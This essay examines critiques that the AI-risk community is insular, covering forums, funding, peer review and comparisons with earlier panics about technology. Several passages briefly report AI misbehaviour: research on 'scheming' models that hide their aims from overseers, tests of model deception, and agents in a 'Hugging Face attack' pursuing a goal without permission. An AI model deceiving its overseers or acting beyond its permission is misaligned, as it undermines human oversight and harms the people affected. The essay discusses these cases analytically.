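Critics of the AI-risk community say its ideas are worse because people who disagree with it seldom check its work. They say its members publish on their own forums, use their own vocabulary and take money from the same few donors, so outsiders who might have found mistakes give up or never start. This complaint is narrower than Cegłowski's and easier to investigate. Most of the evidence is about how the community behaves, rather than whether that behaviour keeps outsiders away or makes its ideas worse.

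### The First Monday study

*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska, Ahlawat and colleagues, 2024) is the fullest description of the AI-risk community. It was published in First Monday, an online journal about the internet. An epistemic culture is the set of practices by which a group produces knowledge and decides what to accept. The five researchers argue that effective altruists, people who study existential risk and people who want to make advanced AI safe have merged into one "epistemic community", with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. They studied how this community sustains itself.

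Ahmed and colleagues begin with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence* and finds web forums about the future of AI. The student decides to work on reducing the risk, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and spends spare time reading safety papers posted to the same forums. They then describe four channels through which the community grows and spreads its ideas: career advice and web forums, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They think outsiders have to understand this culture to evaluate the community's claims, because it combines moral convictions with factual claims. Graves, who thought listeners should judge arguments without considering who made them, would presumably disagree.

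*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), a proposed code of research practice, describes the study as an ethnography that drew on observation of forums, forecasting platforms and prize competitions. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed says that the team began in 2022 and started its search for people working on AI safety with the FTX Future Fund. The fund was the grant-making arm of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange and dissolved when the exchange went bankrupt. According to Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), members of the group also studied how alignment researchers work. Ahmed found most of the interviewees very earnest.

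The study started from one donor's grants, so the people it found are more likely to know each other, and the field may look more closely knit than it is. It also deliberately excludes parallel communities, including "AI ethics" researchers who focus on present harms. It can therefore show that AI safety has forums, favourite books and friendly donors, but not that it has more of them than other young fields. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* cites the study as describing a culture that drives much of today's research and policymaking. That is a causal claim, and a description of one community cannot show how policy would have developed without that community.

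### How the four channels could narrow debate

Career advice reaches people before they have settled views. Ahmed's example is 80,000 Hours, a careers website with roots in effective altruism, which ranks problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are and advertises jobs to match. It told readers that many people worked on AI ethics but almost nobody worked on preventing extinction. Ahmed replies that the problem is no longer neglected, given how much money is arriving. Recruits also tend to read the same few books, such as *Superintelligence* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*, so they meet the case for worrying well before the case against. But some came mainly for companionship. Ahmed noticed that people wanted somewhere to talk about AI risk without stigma, and that some wore effective altruist merchandise while saying they weren't really effective altruists. If people join to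 get away from stigma, ridicule from outside helps keep the community insular.

The main forums are LessWrong, where rationalists have gathered for years, and its more selective offshoot, the AI Alignment Forum. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that a researcher who wants to join the Alignment Forum must gain "significant trust" from existing members, for example by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. Doing alignment work professionally is not enough, so a professor with twenty years of publications would have to start as a newcomer, and some prefer not to.

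Private vocabulary keeps outsiders from following the discussion and insiders from recognising their own ideas in other people's journals. Transformer describes annoyance among researchers in natural language processing, the older study of how computers handle text. They say newcomers to mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, ignore mainstream academic venues and so keep rediscovering existing methods. This is one of the few specific harms to the research itself that critics name.

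Forecasts give the community dates to plan around, but people can mistake a guess for a finding when it is repeated often. *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that models built on made-up numbers produce made-up results. It also argues that forecasters, including those behind *AI 2027*, use METR's benchmark of long tasks as evidence for things it does not measure.

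The worry about research is that sympathetic readers let weak papers through. Transformer quotes a 2025 paper on "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from its overseers. The paper compares this research to the attempts fifty years ago to teach apes language, when hopeful researchers read too much into what the animals did. It points out that a small, overlapping group writes most of the scheming papers, and that the group's members already believed dangerously capable AI was near. The paper describes the risk as serious and therefore calls for more careful experiments.

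Critics give prize competitions the least attention. A sponsor who sets the question and picks the judges can steer a field with little money, and someone who thinks the question is bad has no contest to enter. A sponsor can also pay people to find mistakes, as the *AI 2027* forecasters did.

### Money and urgency

The same few donors fund much of this. The host of the podcast Into AI Safety estimated that philanthropists and other funders spent about $180 million on AI safety in 2024, with about $136 million of it coming from Open Philanthropy. That foundation, since renamed Coefficient Giving, has close ties to effective altruism. Grantees who depend on one foundation have a reason to study what interests its staff. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability misguided and blamed it on the tastes of Anthropic's leaders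 and associated grantmakers.

It's harder to show that the money silences criticism. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article on insularity. David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University and probably the community's most persistent academic critic, told Into AI Safety that money from effective altruists had largely paid for his earlier post at Oxford and that he now holds a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another of the community's donors. These two cases show that the money doesn't silence all criticism, but a junior researcher without Thorstad's reputation might still reasonably decide not to risk criticizing a donor.

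Urgency may matter more than money, because it gives people a principled reason to skip checks. Jacob Hilton, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that someone who expects AI to take off within two years might feel there was no time to spend on writing. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which at the frontier is like three years elsewhere. The notes to *AI Safety’s Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, another podcast episode, describe a community that is sustained by urgency and keeps reproducing it.

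This reasoning is circular, because the belief that little time is left is the reason for not waiting for review and also one of the claims that most needs checking. But urgency can be justified, and if the danger is close, a slow answer could be useless. That is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but it doesn't justify avoiding review altogether, since a laboratory can use a result while referees are still reading it.

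### Thorstad on standards of evidence

Part of Thorstad's complaint is that when, around 2021, he wanted to reply to the more extreme worries about AI, people kept sending him to forum posts, chats and blogs. He writes a blog himself, but did not think such material met the standard for a scholarly response. He chose to address the singularity hypothesis because two philosophers he respected, Bostrom and David Chalmers, had defended it in print. The hypothesis is that some quantity, usually intelligence, will grow at an accelerating rate until it produces a sharp break with human history, typically with machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

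Thorstad was irritated by people who told him, as many did, that they had never claimed the growth would accelerate, only that AI would keep improving until it reached roughly human level. He considers this a different claim, and says that those who call it the "weak" singularity hypothesis cite nobody for the definition. Barnett and his coauthors had a similar difficulty because there was no standard text. A critic who refutes one version of an argument can always be told that serious people hold another. Sometimes this reply is evasive, but often it comes up only because thousands of people are discussing the subject in public and some have better arguments than others.

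METR estimated in November, after Thorstad wrote, that AI accounted for part of the speed-up at Anthropic. This supports the claim of acceleration, but it does not yet show that the growth will continue until machines are far more capable than humans, which the hypothesis also requires.

Thorstad found *AI 2027* disheartening and thought its writers could do much better research. He thought they had packaged it as a story so it would go viral, and said that when he looked closely, the arguments "really weren't there". He said that anyone can persuade people on the internet, so a writer who persuades readers without making them think carefully needs to be right, because those readers won't catch mistakes.

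In June 2025, within three months of the AI 2027 forecast, a forum user called titotal published a long critique of the models behind its dates. The forecasters agreed that a graph they had shared did not fairly represent what their model usually predicted. They also dropped one of their arguments, promised titotal $500 for pointing out mistakes, and later published a full *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. The economist Tyler Cowen saw the episode as a reason they should have submitted the work to a journal. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thezvi was baffled by this, since the forecasters had just received a detailed public review.

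The stronger part of Cowen's point is that a journal's referees would have reviewed the forecast before millions of people saw it. According to thezvi, titotal examined it closely only because so many people had viewed it. The same faults might have gone uncorrected in a less popular paper. Thorstad has also argued that forum comments are a poor substitute for peer review because commenters often aren't specialists, aren't protected by anonymity and can't stop a bad paper from being published. On the other hand, few journals would have scrutinized a forecast so thoroughly, and few referees see authors concede in public. If Hobbhahn's figure is right, the forum was no faster than the fastest conferences.

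Some people in the community have come to share Thorstad's view. The 2026 forum post *EA organizations should pay experts to peer review their paper drafts* proposes paying for scrutiny that the movement's own readers may not provide, and cites his argument.

### Does talk of extinction shut researchers out?

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue that tying the phrase "AI safety" to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach safety from another angle, lead the public to think that safety work is only about doomsday, and turn people who reject doomsday predictions against safety measures in general. Thorstad makes the same complaint more bluntly and calls it a capture of the term. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, start from the idea that any project to prevent or reduce harm from AI belongs to the field, and argue that the way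 safety researchers and organisations talk is in tension with it.

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh surveyed AI safety research by searching two large scholarly databases on November 1, 2023, for papers on AI that also mentioned words such as "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, then read the 2,783 candidates and kept 383. They sorted these by the risk each one addressed. The largest group dealt with noise and outliers, meaning data that is faulty or unlike the system's training data. The smallest dealt with undesirable behaviour, such as an agent tampering with its own reward signal, and included the few papers that discuss existential risk directly.

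Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety is much broader than the extinction debate suggests and continues the older engineering of aircraft and power stations. Their search terms partly influenced this conclusion. A search for "robust" will find many papers on noisy data, because robustness in machine learning usually means coping with noise. As they acknowledge, their review also left out LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and most unreviewed preprints, so it omits much of the AI-risk community's work.

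The three drawbacks are things that might happen, and the review was not designed to test them. If anything, the 383 papers suggest that researchers could work on safety without accepting the extinction framing. Those researchers may still have received fewer grants or less attention as a result, which a count of publications would not show. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh do describe a divisive and sometimes unhealthy atmosphere. They also say that existential risk remains worth studying, and hope that a wider range of researchers would bring new perspectives to it.

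### *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

A reader who replied to Transformer's article thought the community's insularity also made it bad at communicating with outsiders. The reader wrote that researchers who speak mostly to each other publish raw technical papers and appeal to abstract calculations about billions of future lives. Yudkowsky and Soares's book was an attempt to communicate better with the public, and it reached the New York Times bestseller list within weeks of its publication in September 2025.

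The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* is a useful review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book because the reviewer agrees with about half of it and has argued with Yudkowsky about the rest for years. The reviewer finds Yudkowsky's own style polarising and extraordinarily wordy, though Soares made it readable, and thinks two people trying to warn the world should have hired a better editor. The reviewer then more or less dismisses these complaints, because the only important question about a book claiming that everyone will die is whether it is right.

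The complaints about the book's argument are more serious. In the reviewer's reconstruction, the book argues for three premises: a superintelligent AI could destroy humanity, it would almost surely want something that destroys us as a side effect, and every existing plan to prevent this will fail. The reviewer finds the first convincing and compares our plans for containing such a machine to five-year-olds plotting to steal biscuits from their parents. On the second, the reviewer began and finished the book unsure whether anyone could shape an AI's wants well enough.

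The reviewer also found two premises that the book relies on but barely defends. The first is that nobody will soon be able to build a superintelligence that answers questions brilliantly but has no long-term goals of its own. The second is that it makes no sense to wait for more warning signs. The reviewer thinks most of the intelligent disagreement is about the first premise, because many people picture a much better ChatGPT rather than a machine with plans. The Hugging Face attack is relevant to both premises. OpenAI's agents pursued a goal without anyone's permission, which is not how a question-answering machine behaves. But the attack was also a serious warning before any catastrophe, which the reviewer had not been sure the world would get.

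When a book leaves out premises, it is hard to separate problems with its writing from problems with its argument. Someone who has followed the debate for twenty years can supply the premises and judge whether they hold. A newcomer may not notice the gap, or may sense that something is wrong and stop reading. The reviewer had to reconstruct half the argument and looked for a missing step in the book's online notes. A better editor could have made sure the book stated these premises, but that would not have shown that they were true.

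Even people in the community who agree about the danger disagree about which way of speaking puts outsiders off. Moderates think that extreme claims drive people away and that some of those claims will turn out to be wrong. Yudkowsky thinks the moderates are the ones who sound absurd, because they say that AI might end life on Earth and then ask companies to accept voluntary audits. One reviewer did not know which side the public would prefer.

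### Who shut out whom

The usual defence of publishing on forums is that universities rejected the subject first. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed work on alignment and existential risk as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra of Harvard compared their suspicion to how people feel about someone recruiting for a religion. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) supports this account. It says that no known technical research agenda discussed existential risk from AI at length, and it describes much of the existing thinking as informal. A researcher who wanted expert referees at that time would have had trouble finding any outside the forums.

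This explains how the habits began better than why they last. *Axes for Sociotechnical Inquiry in AI Research* (2021) found that AI safety still had no independent conference but did have regular workshops at NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, three of the main AI conferences. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Applications to MATS, a programme that pairs beginners with experienced safety researchers, rose about twentyfold in three years. These figures show little sign of deterrence, but they count recruits, and the complaint was about critics. When Krueger asked researchers outside universities why they avoided academic venues, a common answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, which is the insularity critics fear. Other common answers were that they did not know how to write such papers and that they were too busy.

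Peer review in machine learning also works poorly. Overworked reviewers pass papers to ChatGPT, a practice the conference ICML has condemned. Most researchers in the field post their work online before peer review, and Adam Gleave, who founded the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen a big paper on Twitter by the time it reaches a conference. Weak scrutiny does not always favour alarm. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company held claims about how good AI would be to a much lower standard than discussion of its downsides.

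The critics also have their own circles. The study by Ahmed and colleagues appeared in a special issue on AI and power. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, quotes the issue's editors, who argue that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what anyone can say in mainstream computer science journals. The editors have a position, as LessWrong does, but that does not make the study wrong. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) examined the links between more than 6,000 papers in AI safety and AI ethics and found that researchers mostly connect with others in their own field, with only fragile ties across the two. These links do not show which field is avoiding the other.

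### Testing whether outsiders are deterred

Nearly all the evidence that outsiders stay away comes from one ethnography and the testimony of people such as Thorstad, Krueger and Saphra. These people know the field well, and their accounts agree on a good deal, but each of them eventually engaged with the community. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked participants a standard list of questions about where AI safety is heading. Interviews of this kind are good for learning what insiders think, but they cannot reach researchers who read a few forum posts and went back to their own fields.

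An experiment could test whether the AI-risk community's language deters machine learning researchers from safety work. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a survey in which 68 percent of these researchers wanted the field to give safety more priority, up from 47 percent in a similar survey in 2016. Some of the rise may come from differences in definition, since the later survey described safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone could repeat the survey, giving that description to a random half of the respondents and describing the same research to the other half in terms of extinction and the vocabulary of AI-risk forums. Asking both groups afterwards to review a real paper would be a better measure than asking for their opinion. If far fewer in the second group agreed to do the review,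 the framing would be deterring people.

That would still leave open whether the community's ideas suffer. The proposal to pay outside experts could help answer this. Organisations could send those experts a random sample of forum papers mixed with conference papers, hide where each came from, and compare how many mistakes the experts find in each group.

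## Comparison with earlier technology panics

People who cannot check the arguments about AI often turn to history. They recall that earlier generations feared coffee, novels and radio, and conclude that fear of AI is the latest example of an old habit. *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change*, a 2025 editorial, places AI last in a series of feared changes that starts with the invention of writing. This argument also takes the outside view, but it looks at past warnings rather than at the character of the people who give them. One advantage over Cegłowski's version is that the old alarms are over, so anyone can look up how they ended.

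### Cohen's theory of moral panic

Cohen's *Folk Devils and Moral Panics* (1972) gave the idea of a moral panic its standard form. Cohen, a sociologist, studied the British reaction to the Mods and Rockers, two youth groups who clashed at seaside resorts in the 1960s. In his account, a panic begins when a condition, episode, person or group comes to be seen as a threat to society's values. The mass media present it in a stereotyped way. Editors, bishops and politicians then denounce it, and accredited experts offer diagnoses and solutions. The authorities work out a way of coping or, more often, fall back on one they already have. The trouble then fades from view, or gets worse and becomes more visible. The panic may be forgotten except in folklore, or it may lead to new laws.

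Later sociologists reduced this to five features: concern, hostility towards the people held responsible, broad agreement that something must be done, a reaction out of proportion to the harm, and volatility (the panic flares up and dies down quickly). Garland (2008), in *On the concept of moral panic*, thought the list left out two things that mattered to Cohen: moral soul-searching, and the conviction that the trouble is a symptom of deeper decay, which people express by saying "it's not just this".

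AI alarmism fits the pattern of a moral panic only in part. There is plenty of concern, and the attention that brought Coxon's post a hundred million views looks volatile. But Cohen thought a panic was by definition temporary, and the modern warning about AI has been around since at least 2014. There is also no consensus, because experts openly disagree about extinction. Cohen also thought a successful panic needed a suitable enemy, meaning a soft target with little power. He used this to explain why the murder of Stephen Lawrence, a black teenager stabbed in London in 1993, never produced a full moral panic about racism in the police. The police were able to deny and deflect the charge, and AI companies can do so at least as well.

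### Out of proportion to what?

A widely shared worry is a moral panic only if it is out of proportion to the harm. Cohen gave an example of how to test for this. If officials know that about 200 people a year make bogus claims for asylum, a newspaper that says bogus asylum seekers are flooding the country is exaggerating, and we can judge that without a theory of justice. Cohen accepted that no universal scale of seriousness exists, but he thought some gaps between harm and reaction were too large to dispute.

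The example works because someone can count the claims. Garland points out that the thing to be measured is often a potential threat rather than something that has already happened. Extinction by AI is entirely a potential threat. If the chance of extinction is 10 percent, the expected toll among the 8.2 billion people now alive is 820 million, and it is hard to think of an excessive public reaction. If the chance is one in a million, the expected toll is 8,200, about as many people as die on the world's roads in two and a half days, and the reaction of September 2026 looks absurd. So a critic who calls the alarm a moral panic has already decided that the risk is small. The critic may be right, but can't use the label as evidence for that.

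Garland describes how Philip Jenkins, who had written several books on moral panics, set out to debunk the fear that child pornography was common on the web. Jenkins instead found a substantial amount of it, much of it worse than he had imagined. After a decade of arguing that one menace after another was overblown, he was now trying to raise public concern about a neglected one. His knowledge of moral panics had led him to expect the wrong thing, and he could correct that only by studying what people were afraid of.

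The same theory also allows for underreaction. Cohen thought societies often deny or ignore terrible things, and in a later introduction to his book he said he would like to encourage something like a moral panic about massacres and torture. People who warn about AI would say they are trying to do much the same.

### Orben's cycle

In 1941 Mary Preston, an American pediatrician, reported that more than half of the several hundred children she had studied were severely addicted to crime dramas on the radio and in films. She compared the habit to a chronic alcoholic's drinking. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million by 1940. Few parents today would mind if their children listened to a radio play instead of using their phones.

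Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, begins with Preston's study and argues that the same thing keeps happening. Orben is a psychologist, and she named the cycle after Sisyphus, who had to roll a boulder uphill forever. It has four stages:

1. The public becomes worried about a new technology. One reason is technological determinism, the belief that technology drives social change and that people can do little to steer it. Orben cites a survey in which 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force nobody can stop.
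2. Politicians encourage the worry or profit from it, and hand the search for answers to scientists.
3. The scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from the last technology to the new one.
4. Their results come too slowly to guide policy. By then another technology has become popular, and the cycle restarts.

Television set off a similar panic in the middle of the twentieth century. An American task force named television violence as a major contributor to violence in society, although important earlier research had found that television did not make children more aggressive. An editorial in a medical journal later urged professionals not to play down television's effects just because rigorous evidence was missing.

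Orben was criticizing wasted research and bad policy, not claiming that new technologies are safe. According to the University of Cambridge, where she works, she and J. Nathan Matias argue in a later *Science* paper that technology companies use the slow pace of research to resist regulation. They want researchers to start testing remedies before anyone has proved that a product causes harm, and they would require less evidence against companies that obstruct independent study. Her views therefore offer little support to anyone who cites her cycle as a reason to wait for proof about AI.

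Her cases also differ from the extinction warnings because they concern children and how they spend their free time. The closest AI equivalents are fears about chatbots as companions or as a way to cheat at school. The second stage fits AI better, since governments have asked scientists for large reports on AI risk. The third fits less well, because researchers checking whether a new model deceives its overseers can often reuse the tests that detected deception in the previous one.

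A related explanation is that people distrust whatever arrived after they grew up. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, a psychological study, found that personal experience of an innovation makes people less likely to believe that it corrupts the young. It adds that a truly dangerous innovation could still come along. If unfamiliarity explained the fear of AI, the people who build it should be the calmest, but Marks reported that more senior staff at AI companies tend to be more worried. This evidence isn't decisive, because people who already feared AI may have chosen to work at these companies, and many university experts know the technology well and are not alarmed.

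### Thierer on threat inflation

Orben mostly blames institutions, whereas Thierer (2013), in *Technopanics, Threat Inflation, and the Danger of an Information Technology Precautionary Principle*, puts more weight on rhetoric. Adam Thierer, then at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, was writing about the internet. He starts with the fear appeal, in which a speaker describes a frightening situation, claims that a certain course of action will bring it about, and concludes that nobody should take that course. MIRI's case has this structure: a superintelligence would kill everyone, continued development will produce one, and so development must stop.

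Thierer suggests asking whether there is evidence for the premises, whether something else might cause the harm, whether it would affect everyone in the same way, and whether a milder remedy would work. These are sensible questions, and people in the AI-risk community often argue about the first and last.

Thierer borrows a definition from foreign policy studies, in which a fear appeal becomes threat inflation when elites stir up more concern than "a disinterested analysis would justify". He then describes how such fears reinforce themselves. Activists and researchers with reputations or grants at stake stress the worst findings, journalists report those findings because bad news sells, and politicians want voters to see them acting. After enough repetition, people accept that the danger is real. Most panics pass, perhaps because people get used to the technology or because the press moves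 on. Thierer thinks that in the meantime they make people suspicious of each other, reduce the credibility of those who raise false alarms, draw attention from more serious risks, and build support for controls on information.

Thierer most fears the precautionary principle, which he describes as a ban on new technologies until their makers prove them harmless. He prefers resilience, or letting people try things and dealing with problems as they arise. When Google launched Gmail in 2004, some privacy advocates wanted to stop it from scanning messages to choose advertisements. By 2012, about 425 million people were using it. Thierer treats this as a panic that faded, but the critics' objection had some merit, since Google stopped using the contents of emails to target advertisements in 2017.

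*The AI Technopanic and Its Effects* (Weiss-Blatt, Thierer and Barkley, 2024) applies the idea to AI and calls 2023 and early 2024 banner years for such panics. The definition has the same weakness as the moral panic label, because a disinterested analysis would first have to estimate the risk. Resilience also requires people to survive their mistakes. A Gmail user who disliked the scanning could close the account. Thierer has a good argument against rules aimed at harms people can notice and repair, including many proposed AI rules, but it does little to answer Graves's point about experiments that must not go wrong.

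### Coffee and grey goo

In December 1675 Charles II ordered the coffee houses of England to close, complaining that people spread malicious rumours about his government in them. He withdrew the order within weeks because of the outcry, before it took effect, so the alarm did almost no harm but didn't prevent anything either.

The king was partly right, because coffee houses did become a danger to monarchs. People who wanted to change the government met in them, and in July 1789 Camille Desmoulins called a Paris crowd to arms outside the Café de Foy, two days before the fall of the Bastille. Later generations find the king's alarm funny because they like coffee and don't want an absolute monarchy.

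Fear of grey goo resembles fear of AI more closely, because it involved the end of all life. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined molecule-sized machines that could build almost anything, including copies of themselves. If such machines escaped and fed on living matter, they might reduce the biosphere to dust. Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, made the idea famous in 2000 when he wrote in *Wired* that humanity should give up some lines of research. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering judged self-replicating machines too remote to need regulating, and asked for research into whether ordinary nanoparticles were toxic. The same year Drexler co-wrote a paper explaining that molecular-scale factories would not need machines that roam and copy themselves.

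Self-replicating nanomachines have not reduced the world to "grey goo", but the alarm didn't prevent this, since nobody had come close to building one. The alarm mainly harmed Drexler's own field. He later complained that the scientists who ran America's nanotechnology programme were so eager to avoid being associated with grey goo that they dismissed molecular manufacturing as impossible, and the money went to new materials instead. The case differs from AI in that no company was selling early replicators and promising investors better ones the following year.

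### Nuclear power and *The Population Bomb*

Fear of nuclear power probably caused deaths. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, and researchers found no clear effect on the health of people nearby, but the accident hardened American opposition to new reactors. Fear was only one cause of the industry's decline. Utilities had begun cancelling orders several years earlier, when construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed.

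Germany is a clearer case because it closed working reactors. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, the government shut eight of them, and the last three closed in April 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that fossil fuels replaced much of the lost power and that the extra air pollution killed about 1,100 people a year.

The fear also did some good. After Three Mile Island, American regulators demanded better training and control rooms, and the utilities set up an institute to inspect each other's plants. The explosion at Chernobyl in 1986 killed about 30 people within months, and international experts expected up to 4,000 eventual deaths among those most exposed. The reactor was badly designed, and critics in the Soviet Union could not campaign openly against it. Nuclear power was dangerous, but coal was far more dangerous per unit of electricity.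 People can call the alarm over nuclear power disproportionate with some confidence because both energy sources have a record of harm that can be measured.

*The Population Bomb* (1968), by the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich, opened with the claim that the battle to feed humanity was over and that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. Famines in that decade killed a few million. The world's population has since more than doubled, and most people eat better than people did then. Ehrlich did not foresee how quickly farmers would adopt the high-yield wheat that Norman Borlaug had bred. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970.

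Ehrlich also discussed a proposal to sterilise every Indian man who had three or more children. He thought the United States should have helped carry it out, and defended this as "coercion in a good cause." Between 1975 and 1977 Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties and ruled by decree. Officials with quotas to fill withheld wages, licences and rations from people who refused sterilisation. Doctors sterilised more than eight million people in a single year, and an official inquiry later counted over 1,700 deaths. India had run a family planning programme since 1952, and American and World Bank officials had been pressing it to do more. Ehrlich's book was not the main cause, but it made such measures seem like common sense to many educated people.

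The new wheat was already in Indian fields when the book came out, so the people who averted the famine were responding to earlier, more practical warnings about food. Defenders of the alarm can still say that worry about population brought money for contraception and farm research.

### Y2K and the preparedness paradox

Both sides of the AI debate like to cite the Y2K bug. Computer memory was once so expensive, at about a dollar per byte in the early 1960s, that programmers stored only the last two digits of a year, so a machine might mistake 2000 for 1900. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Year 2000 Problem*, estimates presented at the first congressional hearing on the subject, in April 1996, put the cost of repairs at $30 billion for the American government's computers and up to $600 billion for the world's.

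Y2K repairs were expensive, though federal agencies spent much less than $30 billion. Their total was a little over $8 billion, according to Computerworld's *U.S. Congress Backs Federal Efforts on Y2K* (2000). A US Senate special committee report, *Investigating the Impact of the Year 2000 Problem*, found that six large financial institutions expected to spend more than $2.4 billion between them, and that AT&T had tripled its estimate from $300 million to $900 million.

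When the date arrived, little happened. The committee's final report, *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), describes most of the documented failures in the United States as minor, localised and short-lived. News On 6's *Y2K Hubbub Largely Forgotten* lists a few failures: computers that processed images from American spy satellites broke down, some shoppers' credit cards were charged twice for the same purchase, and a clock failed in a Japanese nuclear reactor's monitoring system.

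After Y2K, many people decided that experts had fooled them. Harris Miller, who ran the trade association for the American computer industry, replied that nobody tells a surgeon an operation was no big deal because the patient is fine. His reply describes the preparedness paradox, in which a warning that leads people to prevent a disaster later looks like a false alarm. Miller had an interest in making this argument, since his industry had earned a lot of money from the repairs. The paradox is also a convenient excuse for failed predictions, because anyone who makes one can claim that the warning prevented the disaster.

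One way to tell a prevented disaster from an imaginary one is to look for evidence of the problem from before it was fixed. Y2K meets this test because, as the Senate committee reported, engineers had found date faults well before 2000 in medical devices, runway lighting and the systems that control water and electricity.

Another way to judge the American spending on Y2K is to compare countries that prepared more with countries that prepared less. Critics pointed out that Italy, Russia and South Korea spent far less than the United States and also avoided catastrophe. This suggests that the United States overspent, but the evidence is weaker than it seems, because some of those countries depended less on computers and they benefited from software that American companies had already fixed. Countries may also have hidden their problems. Deseret News' *Bennett disbands panel on Y2K bug* quotes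 Senator Robert Bennett, who chaired the Senate's Y2K committee, saying that many people overseas were too embarrassed to report what had gone wrong.

Stephen Horn, who chaired a House subcommittee on the Y2K bug, argued that the money for repairs was well spent because private companies had spent heavily too, and their directors would not have let them waste hundreds of millions of dollars. But directors also fear lawsuits and copy each other, so the companies might well have paid too much. The bug was real, and repairing important systems was probably worth the money, though nobody knows how much of the total spending was justified.

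If governments slow the development of AI and no catastrophe follows, people will argue about it as they argued about Y2K. The closest equivalent to the faults engineers found before 2000 would be misbehaviour that researchers catch in existing models, such as the cheating Christiano describes or the attack on Hugging Face. The comparison still favours the alarmists, because the engineers working on Y2K knew exactly what would fail, on what day, and how to fix it.

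### Leaded petrol and the ozone layer

Some alarms were right and came early enough to be useful. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a New Jersey refinery that made an additive for petrol. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that exhaust from leaded petrol would poison the public too, but so gradually that the fuel would be in use almost everywhere before people noticed. The manufacturers said the additive was safe when handled properly. In 1926 a committee appointed by the US surgeon general found no good grounds for a ban, though it wanted further study.

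The United States began phasing out leaded petrol only in the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. In 2022 Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated that childhood lead exposure had lowered the IQ of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person. Henderson's warning did little harm, but it prevented almost nothing for half a century because the authorities asked for more evidence and then relied on the industry for most of it.

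The warning about ozone proved correct, and governments acted on it. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland calculated that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers disputed the theory, but the United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to limit CFCs, in 1987. Industry found substitutes more cheaply than it had predicted. NASA scientists later simulated a world without the treaty, and it lost two-thirds of its ozone by 2065.

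The worst predicted damage to the ozone layer never happened, yet hardly anyone calls the ozone scare a panic. Scientists had measured the damage as it began, and they understood the chemistry well enough to work out what would have followed if nothing had been done. AI researchers have measured some misbehaviour in AI systems, but they don't understand it nearly well enough to make similar predictions. Even if an effort to prevent an AI catastrophe succeeded, it might never be recognised as having done so.

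### A panic led by the makers

The producers of leaded petrol and CFCs told the public not to worry, but several heads of AI companies have told it to worry. Sasha Luccioni, who studies the environmental costs of AI, and the philosopher Travis LaCroix argue in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F*ck AI'?* (2026) that this inverts Cohen's model of moral panic. In the classic pattern, outsiders such as bishops and newspaper editors raise the alarm about a despised group of people. Luccioni and LaCroix argue that the alarm about AI comes mainly from the chief executives, chief scientists and investors of the leading laboratories, and that the folk devil is an imaginary all-powerful machine. They think the inversion suits the companies, partly because a product that might end civilisation sounds valuable.

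Much of Luccioni and LaCroix's argument concerns the word "AI", which covers working software, research programmes, data centres and machines that do not exist. They say that protesters who denounce "AI" as a single thing help create the impression of one autonomous agent, and that this lets companies avoid responsibility. For example, they argue that talk of rogue agents in the Hugging Face attack made a failure of OpenAI's security look like a quirk of the technology, when ordinary rules on cybersecurity and product safety could have dealt with it.

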